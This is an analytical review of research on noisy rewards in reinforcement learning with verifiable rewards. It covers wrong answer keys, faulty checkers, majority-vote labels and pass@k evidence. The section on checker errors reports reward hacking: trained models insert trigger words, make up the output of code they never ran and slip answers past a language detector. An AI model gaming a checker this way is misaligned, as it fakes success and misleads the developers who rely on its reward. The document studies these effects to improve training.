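A wrong reference answer can teach a model that answer and discourages correct answers to the same question. Zhu and Kang found that a mathematics model trained entirely on wrong labels scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than the same model trained on correct ones. Ordinary annotation mistakes in a database task lowered scores by 5.7 to 12.1 points. Scores fall gradually as the share of wrong labels grows, and some models lose little even when many labels are wrong. Checker errors that a model can trigger on any question are more dangerous, and some destroy its performance almost completely.

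### Why a wrong key is not random error

Suppose the answer key gives the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20 as 200 instead of 210, and four responses end in 210, 210, 200 and 190. The rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 0, which give advantages of −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 and −0.58. Training pushes the two correct responses down as hard as the one ending in 190, and it pushes the response ending in 200 up three times as hard.

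The checker rejects both correct responses and accepts one of the two wrong ones, so J for this question is 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. If a key holds only a wrong answer, the false-negative rate is 100%, so J equals minus the false-positive rate and can't be positive. Here, J ranges from −1, when every wrong response ends in 200, to 0, when none does and the question gives no signal.

Random errors sometimes reward wrong responses, but repeated visits to a question still favour the correct one. If a checker flips 10% of its verdicts at random, the correct answer, 210, still earns the reward nine times out of ten. With a wrong key, the checker gives a response the same verdict on every visit. Rad and colleagues predict that if J is positive, errors only slow learning, but their error rates are the same for every question. When some keys are wrong, J can be well above zero over the whole dataset and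 still be negative on particular questions.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label active if the model sometimes produces it and inactive if it never does. They tested the effect of inactive labels by training Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model, on 800 mathematics questions and replacing some of the reference answers with strings that the model would hardly ever write. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 24.8% before training to 44.5% with 10% of the answers replaced, but only to 36.1% with half replaced. Inactive labels don't push the model in any direction, so the difference comes from losing the training signal from those questions, which is a large loss when there are only 800.

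The team also saw correct learning on questions with wrong labels. In a run where half of the labels were wrong, the model's most common answer became correct more often on wrongly labelled questions as well as on the others. The two groups improved together early in training, and then the wrongly labelled questions fell behind. The team's explanation is that all questions share the same network, so a method learned on one question carries over to others. In their analysis, the correct answer keeps gaining on the wrong label if the share of wrong labels stays below

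$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

Here $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled questions, and $\gamma$ measures how much an update on correctly labelled questions helps with wrongly labelled ones. If the advantages are equally large and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the threshold is one third. The proof assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong label.

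### Training on labels that are really wrong

That assumption mostly fails for the data Zhu and Kang used. They started from labels that Shao and colleagues had treated as incorrect, each of which was the model's most common answer. When they checked 20 by hand, eight were correct. Their full check removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 questions. Incomplete answer keys accounted for 9.0%, and the rest were correct answers in a form the original checker hadn't recognized.

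GPT-5 Pro listed the valid answers to each question, and GPT-5 judged whether a label matched any of them. An invalid answer on a list could remove a wrong label unnecessarily, which does no harm. A missing answer is worse because it could leave a correct label in the "wrong" set. The final hand check of 100 examples found no errors by the grading model, which puts its error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. Still, if only 16.4% of the original labels were correct, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct ones only about 1% of the time. If some correct labels remain, the experiment understates the damage from wrong ones.

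Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the verified wrong labels for about 600 steps, with groups of 16 responses. They compared this run with one that used correct labels, one that rewarded any boxed answer, and one that used a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as each question's answer key.

- Wrong labels gave accuracy 9.0 points below correct labels on MATH-500, 10.0 points below on AIME problems and 8.5 points below on AMC problems.
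- They did no better than the format reward, and on some tests did several points worse.
- Random whole numbers left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained self, even though Zhu and Kang stopped that run early because it was collapsing.

The first three fall in the order that J predicts. A format reward treats correct and wrong answers alike, so J is about zero, while a wrong label that the model already favours makes J negative. The random numbers that led to collapse are a different signal from the random rewards that gave Shao and colleagues gains. Random rewards go to correct and wrong responses equally often, whereas a random number used as the reference answer rewards only responses that happen to end in that number, which are almost always wrong. It also rewards them regardless of their reasoning, while a wrong label that the model itself produced often comes from partly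 sound reasoning.

### Noise rates and repeated attempts

Zhu and Kang also mixed wrong and correct labels. Compared with training on fully correct labels, average accuracy over five test sets fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. They conclude that no rate of wrong labels is safe. The 1.5-point drop could be partly due to chance, but accuracy fell consistently as the rate rose.

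At high error rates, wrong labels did less damage than flipped rewards. Lv and colleagues' Qwen model learned nothing when they flipped the rewards on half of the questions, whereas training on half wrong labels typically ended 3 to 7 points below training on correct ones. The values of J may explain why. Flipping a question's rewards makes its J equal to −1, so with half of the questions flipped, the average is exactly zero. A wrong key rewards only one of the many possible wrong answers, so J usually lies between −1 and 0. With half of the keys wrong, the average therefore stays positive, and training still favours correct answers overall.

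The damage was clearer when the models had several attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The model trained on wrong labels beat the untrained model only at k = 1, and only slightly. With more attempts, it fell up to 6.1 points behind. The model trained on correct labels beat all the others at every k, by 4.6 to 16.6 points.

Zhu and Kang blame a loop in which training reinforces the model's own mistakes. The model collected 2.5 times as much reward on wrong labels as on correct ones, because the wrong labels were the answers it already gave most often. Its outputs also became less varied, with entropy 9% lower on average than under correct labels. A model that concentrates on one wrong answer is less likely to reach the right one over repeated attempts, which fits the pass@k results.

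Models trained on wrong labels also wrote shorter responses, averaging 932 tokens on AIME problems, compared with 1,343 for models trained on correct labels. Zhu and Kang take this as a sign of weaker reasoning, but length is only an indirect measure of reasoning. The pass@k results are better evidence because they count solved problems.

### Were the earlier findings invalid?

Zhu and Kang call earlier evidence that RLVR tolerates noise "invalid" because some of the supposedly wrong labels were correct. By their own figures, those correct labels can explain only part of the difference between their results and the earlier ones. On MATH-500, Shao and colleagues found that wrong labels gave results 5.0 points below correct labels, while Zhu and Kang found a gap of 9.0 points. In Zhu and Kang's data, the average loss grew by 8.3 points as the share of wrong labels rose from 10% to 100%. If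 the growth was roughly even, making 16.4% of the labels correct would recover about 1.5 of the 4.0 points between the two gaps.

Training length probably explains some of the rest. Zhu and Kang trained on wrong labels for 600 steps, but their model peaked at around step 200 and then got worse. Shao and colleagues stopped at step 300, so their model had less time to decline. Zhu and Kang didn't use the original, unfiltered labels in any of their four main runs, so they didn't measure the effect of filtering directly.

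The main claim of Shao and colleagues was that wrong labels could improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 24.1 points. Zhu and Kang still found an improvement over the untrained model at a single attempt, but it was slight. A few correct labels can't explain such a large drop in the gain. The more likely explanation is the low starting score in the original experiment, which other research groups raised just by changing the prompt.

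Zhu and Kang raise a different objection to Lv and colleagues, arguing that random flips are a poor model of practice, where a rule-based checker gives the same answer the same verdict each time. The flipping experiments are therefore limited as evidence about wrong reference answers, but they still measure how training responds to random error. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two sets of results in the same way, treating random flips as a different kind of noise from wrong labels that follow the model's own errors.

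The effect of wrong answers depends on the model and subject as well as the type of noise. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced a share of the correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, across seven combinations of model and subject. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong labels in mathematics and science. Llama models degraded at 50%, as did Qwen on problems about graphs. On MATH, Llama's training reward rose almost identically whatever the share of wrong labels, which the paper interprets as a sign that the model was memorizing answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* repeated the incorrect-label experiment and found the same split between Qwen and Llama.

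The choice of questions may explain why these Qwen models did better than Zhu and Kang's. A model has a most frequent wrong answer even to questions it usually gets right, but on those questions it gives the correct answer more often before training begins. The labels from Shao and colleagues come only from questions where the model's most common answer was wrong. This suggests that wrong reference answers do the most harm on questions where the model already favours the wrong answer, but nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of question directly.

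### Why changing the algorithm did not help

Zhu and Kang trained with five modified versions of GRPO on a dataset with half its labels wrong. None beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO with correct labels. *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026), a summary by Bridgewater AIA Labs, the investment firm's research group to which Kang belongs, reports that the five did no better on AIME and AMC than training with a format reward.

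One of the five was the forward correction that Cai and colleagues designed for noisy rewards. Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rate, which a developer wouldn't normally know. At an error rate of 50%, the correction replaces rewards of 1 and 0 with +0.5 and −0.5. In the example with the wrong key, the four responses get −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5. The response ending in 200 is still the only one that training makes more likely.

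Other error rates change the rewards but leave an accepted response exactly one point above a rejected one. The backward correction has the same weakness. It rescales all the rewards, but the accepted response still gets the higher one as long as the estimated J is positive. A correction could help only if it reversed the reward on wrongly labelled questions and left the others alone, but a developer who knew which questions those were could fix or remove them instead.

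The other variants also leave the wrong preference in place:

- Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The advantages in the example become −0.25, −0.25, +0.75 and −0.25, with the same signs as before.
- DAPO and a method called truncated importance sampling discard groups in which every response gets the same reward. This removes questions whose wrong label no response matches, and keeps the questions whose wrong label the model does produce.
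- DAPO and another variant, SAPO, also change the clipping rule. But Zhu and Kang made only one update per batch of responses, and clipping has almost no effect on a first update.

This was therefore a weak test of the clipping variants. They might behave differently with several updates per batch, although clipping treats a correct response the same as one that matches a wrong reference answer.

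Yang and colleagues tried to repair the labels during training. Their method replaces a label with the model's most common answer once that answer has stayed the same over time and grown steadily more frequent. When half of the labels were wrong but inactive, the method raised average accuracy on the six tests from 36.1% to 44.9%, about the level reached with only 10% wrong. Across all noise rates, it raised accuracy by an average of 3.6 points with inactive wrong labels and 3.9 with active ones.

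The method depends on the most common answer being right. If that answer is wrong, according to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it becomes the label, training makes it more frequent, and it wins the next vote by a larger margin. Zhu and Kang's labels were wrong answers that had already won such a vote, so on questions like those the method could easily restore the wrong label.

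### Mistakes that people made

Zhu and Kang also tested mistakes made by human annotators, because their mathematics labels came from a model. They used BIRD, a set of plain-language questions about databases, each with a stored query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The checker runs the model's query and the stored one and gives a reward of 1 if the results match.

Suppose the question is how many customers live in Prague, but the stored query counts their orders. A model that counts customers returns a different number and gets no reward, while one that makes the same mistake as the annotator and counts orders gets the full reward.

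The researchers took 600 random training items and corrected 372 of them (62%), with one researcher proposing each correction and a second checking it independently. They then trained five models, from 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected items for ten passes through the data. They tested the models on 498 items from BIRD's development set, 161 of which another group, Arcwise, had already corrected.

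For all five models, training on the original items gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones. With Cai and colleagues' forward correction, set to the measured rate of 62%, the models were still 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on the corrected items. On GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the correction did clearly worse than plain GRPO on the same flawed items.

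This is the best evidence that ordinary label errors matter, because the mistakes are real and the result holds across models from several developers. But the error rate is very high, and 5% wrong labels would presumably do much less harm. With only 600 items, each model was also trained on the same mistakes ten times. The gaps are between two trained models, so they don't show that training on the original items made any model worse than it was before.

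### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues studied faults in the checker rather than in the answer key. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with several kinds of deliberate checker error. They then measured each model's true accuracy with one attempt per problem.

| Checker error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
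|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
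| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did little harm to Qwen, but OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic false negatives only delayed learning in most runs, because a model can learn to avoid whatever the checker wrongly rejects. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that got its answers past the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

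Systematic false positives were much worse. When the checker accepted answers within 10% of the right one, nearly every response earned the reward by about step 50, so the reward gave almost no signal and accuracy stopped rising.

The two trigger words had different effects because they led to different behaviour. To earn the reward for "Certainly", the models opened with that word and otherwise worked through the sum as usual. For "python", they wrote code that they couldn't run and made up its output. One such response gave −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637.

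Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage that a perfect checker would give response $y_i$. A negative value means that responses with the trigger tend to be worse than others in their group. The team tested this by training a separate model for each of about 60 three-word phrases. Four of them show the pattern:

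| Phrase that earned the reward | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had an equally negative conditional advantage but was rarer, and it disappeared during training before it could cause harm. The most harmful errors are therefore false positives whose trigger is already common in the model's outputs and is associated with wrong answers.

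A checker's error rate at the start of training doesn't reliably predict how well the models will do. Narrowing the 10% margin so that the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer reduced its errors at first, but the models did worse, probably because they learned to overshoot or undershoot. Making the error less predictable helped, since the models didn't exploit the undeserved reward for "python" when they received it only half of the time. Using a perfect checker on every tenth step largely rescued the runs that had stalled, but preventing the "python" collapse required one on every second step.

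A wrong reference answer also causes systematic false positives, and their trigger always occurs in a wrong response. In the example with four responses, a perfect checker would give the response ending in 200 an advantage of −1, the worst value a trigger can have. But ending in 200 earns a reward on only one question, whereas writing "python" earned one on all of them. Gupta and Joshi therefore class wrong labels as errors that a model can't exploit, even though Zhu and Kang's model collected plenty of reward from them. Because the model has no general trick to learn, its accuracy declines gradually instead of collapsing.

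This protection disappears if the wrong reference answers share a mistake. If annotators regularly counted orders when a question asked about customers, a model could learn that habit on some questions and earn rewards for it on many others. Zhu and Kang's database results are consistent with this, but they didn't sort the 372 faulty items by type of mistake, so we don't know how the harm from repeated mistakes compares with the harm from isolated ones.

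## What does a correct checker add?

Correct rewards usually beat spurious ones, but the margin varies widely between models. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, OLMo2 checkpoints from late in pretraining improved with correct rewards, while random ones had little effect. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B got almost three-quarters of its MATH-500 gain without any information about which answers were right. In the open models tested most, a correct checker seems mainly to make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. One labelled question, or the model's own majority vote, can produce much of the same gain. But training on majority votes collapses at larger scale unless something outside the model corrects them.

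### More reliable, or able to do more?

Training can raise a model's score in two ways. The model may solve problems more often that it used to solve occasionally, or it may solve problems that were previously beyond it. Pass@k helps to tell these apart because it gives the model many attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

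$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 80% of the time and B 0.01% of the time.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6% | 55% | nearly 100% |
| After training | 40% | 50% | 51% |

The trained model is far better at a single attempt, but it has all but lost problem B.

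Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other teams had trained by RLVR. On every benchmark, the trained models led at k = 1, but the untrained ones overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On MinervaMath, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two trained models that do well on AIME 2024 started nearly 30 points ahead of their untrained versions, but the untrained versions still overtook them. Results were similar for code and for questions about images.

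Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve. On AIME 2024, the untrained model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. In one of their own runs, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Making the trained model's outputs as varied as the untrained model's did not close the gap between them, so a loss of variety explains only part of the narrowing.

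A bad prompt can't explain why the untrained models overtook the trained ones. Yue and colleagues gave the untrained models no worked examples, and those models often formatted their answers badly. That lowers their scores, which exaggerates the benefit of training at k = 1 and makes it harder for them to overtake the trained models at larger k.

Lucky guesses are a more serious concern. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on the problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the untrained model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The untrained models' successes were therefore mostly real, although the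 AIME sample is very small.

Their evidence that the untrained model could already produce every solution is weaker. They measured how predictable the trained model's responses were to the untrained model, on 16 responses to each of two AIME problems, and found low perplexity. But perplexity averages over all the tokens in a response. A step that the untrained model would take one time in a thousand raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token response by only 0.7%, even if the solution depends on it.

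Pass@k also can't distinguish a rare ability from a missing one. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of solving it within 256. If training raised its success rate to 50%, the model would seem to have gained a new ability at k = 256, though the untrained model would have solved the problem with more attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that at an astronomically large k, even random tokens would contain a correct solution.

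Pass@k can detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek trained on responses written by DeepSeek-R1 beat the original at every k. Yue and colleagues contrast this kind of training, called distillation, with RLVR, but the two aren't fully separate here, because DeepSeek-R1 was itself produced by applying RLVR to a much larger model. The smaller model learned something new from DeepSeek-R1, but we can't tell from this experiment whether DeepSeek-R1 had acquired that ability in pretraining or through reinforcement learning.

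Later results are mixed. Zhu and Kang also started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained it with correct labels. Their model stayed ahead of the untrained one at every k they tried, though the untrained model might have caught up with more attempts. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards did better on newly generated arithmetic than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model, but a Llama model trained the same way did worse than its untrained version's best of 16. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues.

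On the other side, Gupta and Joshi cite Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) on training without an answer key. Counted together, three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7% more, even though pass@1 held steady or improved. Some losses may come from wrong labels, so this is weaker evidence about training with a correct checker.

The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. Most of the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained on GSM8K and MATH, which resemble a lot of text on the web. Few web pages contain ten-step calculations with arbitrary fractions, so models have more to learn from training on them.

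Even if RLVR only improves reliability, the improvement is valuable, because someone who asks a model one question gets one answer, and pass@256 helps only if something can pick out the correct attempt. Yue and colleagues also found a lot of room for further gains in reliability. With each of the six algorithms they used, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the untrained model's pass@256.

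### One labelled question

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, asked how few labelled questions RLVR needs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on copies of a single question, sampling 1,024 responses to it at every step. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 DeepScaleR questions, including that one, gave the same score. Average accuracy over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with the single question and to 35.9% with all 1,209.

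The question did not have to be special either. The team found its best candidates by first training on all 1,209 questions and ranking them by how much the model's accuracy on each varied, which takes far more than one label. But most questions from the middle and bottom of the ranking also worked, adding roughly 30 points or more on MATH-500.

One of the best questions asks for the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. The untrained model usually got as far as the last step, the cube root of 2,048, and then gave various answers. The root is about 12.7, which the model gave in 57.8% of its attempts, but the stored answer is 12.8, which it gave in 6.3%. Training on the slightly wrong label worked as well as training on the right one. The team then replaced the label with answers that were badly wrong:

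| Training signal for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Best MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same training with the reward removed | 65.4% |
| Stored answer, 12.8 | 74.8% |
| More precise answer, 12.7 | 73.4% |
| Wrong answer that the model sometimes gives, 4 | 57.0% |
| Wrong answer that the model never gives | 64.4% |

Most of the gain didn't depend on a reward. The training objective included an entropy bonus, which favours more varied choices of tokens, and this bonus alone raised accuracy by 27.4 points within 20 steps. A label that was right, or nearly right, added another 8 to 9 points. A wrong label that the model could learn to produce lowered accuracy by about 8 points, while one it never produced made almost no difference. In the larger experiments on wrong reference answers, too, a wrong label did harm only if the model sometimes gave that answer.

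The model reached nearly 100% on its one training question before step 100, yet its test scores kept rising for more than 1,000 steps. This is puzzling, since GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every response succeeds. The entropy bonus also seems to matter, because without it there was little improvement after step 150. Eventually the model filled its answers to the training question with multilingual gibberish, though its answers to test questions stayed readable and accurate.

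A weak starting point accounts for much of the gain. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the version that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions, scored 73.4% on MATH-500 before further training. Training on one question raised its score to 74.6%, and training on all 1,209 raised it to 75.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement from the full set, and from many of the single questions, to the model learning the answer format.

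Training on more questions helped a model that started with a low score. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 2.0% on the six tests before training, 15.0% after training on one question and 22.0% after training on the full set. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, neither one question nor the full set added more than 2.3 points to the average, and Shao and colleagues found that training on one example often failed for models outside the Qwen family.

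### Labels by majority vote

Developers can also train without an answer key by taking labels from the model's own responses. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 responses to each question, took the most common answer as the label, and trained with GRPO on 32 of the responses. A program still compared the answers, but no person or outside source supplied a correct one. They call the method test-time reinforcement learning because they trained directly on each test's questions.

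When trained on majority-vote answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Training the same model on the MATH-500 questions with their true answers gave a similar curve, so the true answers added very little in that experiment. One reason is that the vote was usually right on MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which the majority answer was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 questions, compared with 73% of AIME 2024 questions.

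On AIME, only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards matched those the true answer would have given. This is because a wrong response correctly gets a reward of 0 whenever it differs from the label, even if the label is also wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Lucky hits are common on hard questions because the model's wrong answers are scattered. The untrained model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its answers on average.

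Suppose that none of the 32 responses to a question is correct. Four of them end in 200, which is the winning answer, and the other 28 end in various other wrong numbers. The checker wrongly rewards the four and correctly rejects the 28, so 87.5% of the rewards are right. If 37% of the questions have a correct label and the rest all look like this one, the overall accuracy of the rewards is

$$0.37 \times 100\% + 0.63 \times 87.5\% \approx 92\%$$

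The 92% makes the training signal look better than it is. GRPO learns by comparing responses within a group. In this group, the four responses ending in 200 get an advantage of +2.65 and the other 28 get −0.38, so training pushes the model towards a wrong answer even though seven in eight rewards were right. The useful signal about correct answers must come from the 37% of questions with correct labels, and what the model learns on those has to carry over to the other questions.

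Some of the gain probably has little to do with whether the rewarded answers are correct. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, its accuracy on the easiest problems rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, and its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. A model that averages 2,339 tokens on easy problems is probably failing to finish cleanly. Majority voting can correct that without an answer key, because a response needs a readable answer to match the majority.

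Voting helped much less where the models were weak. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four choices each, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, the smaller model gained 16.8 points, compared with 45.4 on the easiest.

### Where voting breaks down

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong majority. The first is chance. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 25% of the time, the wrong one will outnumber the right one in about a quarter of 64-response samples, but in only about 4% of 640-response samples. The second is that the model gives a wrong answer more often than the right one. If the two percentages are swapped, more samples only make the wrong label more likely.

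Training then makes the second problem worse. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes a loop in which the favoured wrong answer gains votes from round to round, so more responses match the wrong label and the rewards become less accurate.

Training on a small set of test questions can stop before the loop does much damage, but longer training on a full corpus lets the damage build up. Gupta and Joshi report that *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested several rewards that a model computes from its own outputs, and that all of them led to collapse at that scale, by roughly step 1,000 even in the most stable settings. In one run with majority votes, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in about 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising. In another project they cite, the share of correct responses fell from 44.0% to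 2.4% during training on majority votes, again with a rising reward.

A developer who watches only the training reward would mistake such a run for a success. An answer key prevents this because its labels, even the wrong ones, stay the same throughout training, while majority labels get worse as the model does.

Preventing collapse doesn't require a full answer key. According to Gupta and Joshi, *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) used correct labels for 20% of the problems, which stopped the collapse when the problems were targeted but not when they were picked at random. One likely reason is that a label adds nothing where the majority vote is already right. Another project accepted a majority answer only if a program could formally prove it. Its average scores over nine benchmarks matched those from training on true answers for all three models tested, with scores of 35.40% and 35.56%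 in one case. Part of what a correct checker adds in long training is therefore a fixed reference point outside the model, and a fairly small number of well-placed checks can provide it.

### Controls for a claim about a reward

Several comparisons help to show whether a reward caused a gain:

- A run with random rewards shows roughly how much of the gain comes from sampling and updating alone. If a new reward can't beat a coin toss, there is no evidence that it works.
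- A run with a format reward shows how much comes from putting a readable answer where the checker looks for it.
- Models from several families guard against a quirk of one of them, such as Qwen2.5-Math's habit of writing Python that it can't run.
- Tests published after the model reduce the chance that it has memorized the questions.
- Repeated runs with different random seeds show how far scores move by chance. In the one-example study, merely saving the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in a different number format moved its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 39.6%.
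- Pass@k reveals whether a higher average hides problems that the model can no longer solve.

Researchers should also test the untrained model with a prompt that suits it, so that the comparison is fair. Gupta and Joshi recommend most of these controls, along with reporting the final checkpoint as well as the best one. This matters for Wang and colleagues' figures, because they saved a checkpoint every 20 steps and chose which ones to report by their scores on the tests themselves. That favours long runs, which have more checkpoints to choose from.

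### Mostly small Qwen models

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. Some also use other model families, but conclusions about RLVR still depend heavily on one company's models. Qwen2.5-Math in particular tends to write Python in a way that helps it, has a misleading default prompt, and shows signs of contamination. The trained models rarely have more than 32 billion parameters, most of the tasks are mathematical, and several central results come from a single seed. Zhu and Kang's database experiment, which included a model with 685 billion parameters, is an exception.

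Little is therefore publicly known about what a correct checker adds at the scale of the leading companies' training runs. Yue and colleagues leave open whether larger RLVR runs could make a model outperform its untrained version. When they raised the number of responses per question from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the untrained model still overtook the trained one. Even with that increase, their run on a 7-billion-parameter model was far smaller than the largest training runs. Companies rarely publish the comparisons with random rewards or untrained models that would settle the question.

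## Where does human judgment enter a reward that no person gives?

People make their judgments before training starts. They choose and word the questions, record a reference answer to each, and set the rules for comparing answers. The checker then applies those decisions to every response. Because no person scores the responses, a model can't earn rewards by pleasing someone, but people must still state correctly what counts as success. This is true even of formal proof, where a checker that never makes a mistake can still accept a proof of a theorem that was stated incorrectly.

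### From an olympiad problem to a reward

Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad gives the side lengths $a$, $b$ and $c$ of a triangle and asks for a proof that

$$a^2b(a-b) + b^2c(b-c) + c^2a(c-a) \ge 0$$

It then asks when the expression equals zero. The answer is $a=b=c$, meaning the triangle is equilateral. Suppose a developer wants to train a model on this problem.

The developer must first decide whether a problem belongs in the training set. For Big-Math, Albalak and colleagues wanted problems that have a single checkable answer, are hard to guess, and end in something like a number or a formula. Their filters flagged 117,018 multiple-choice questions, 87,984 multi-part questions and 40,509 proofs, with some questions in more than one group. They would probably flag the olympiad problem both for having two parts and for including a proof. *DeepSeek-R1* also left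 out proofs, because DeepSeek-AI found it difficult to determine whether they were correct. A model trained on sets like these practices finding answers but gets no reward for writing proofs.

Developers also decide how hard the questions should be. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed any mathematics question that DeepSeek-R1 could answer in fewer than 2,000 tokens because they judged that it did not need extensive reasoning.

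The developer could keep the olympiad problem by dropping the proof and asking only when the expression equals zero, but this changes what the question tests. Setting $a=b=c$ makes every term zero, so a model can guess the answer and earn the full reward without showing that no other triangle works. Whether that reward is an error depends on what the developer wanted the model to learn, and Gupta and Joshi point out that the intended reward "is already a choice".

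Human judgment also enters in deciding which answers match the stored one. A model might write "$a=b=c$", "$a=b$ and $b=c$" or "the triangle is equilateral". All three are right, but a checker that compares formulas may well reject the one in words. Developers often make this decision by choosing software. Chen and colleagues give the exact version numbers of the two libraries in their checker and call this configuration crucial for judging whether two expressions are equal.

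Whoever writes a programming question has to choose which behaviour the tests cover. Chen and colleagues dropped problems with several valid outputs, because comparing a program's output with one stored output would reject correct programs. They also dropped interactive problems, which need a special judging program. Tests from real software projects may also check details that the task description leaves out, like the exact warning in the pandas task.

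Finally, someone has to settle disputes. When Zhu and Kang corrected their 600 database questions, one researcher proposed each correction and a second checked it. They disagreed on only two, and a third researcher helped resolve those. In ordinary training, a model that gives a valid answer missing from the key gets zero, and nobody reviews the decision.

### When a model does the judging

Models now make many of these decisions. Chen and colleagues drew on NuminaMath, where scanning and parsing had damaged many questions and answers. They had DeepSeek-R1 attempt each question up to eight times and kept the question only if the most common answer matched the key, which left about 49,000 questions.

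The surviving labels reflect the judgment of both the original author and DeepSeek-R1. Either can cause a question to be thrown out, but neither can correct the other. As with Big-Math's filter, a wrong label stays if both make the same mistake. Chen and colleagues found that the questions the model never solved were often ambiguous or damaged, which suggests that others among them were sound. The models they trained had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's responses, so it influenced both how those models reasoned and which questions they were trained on.

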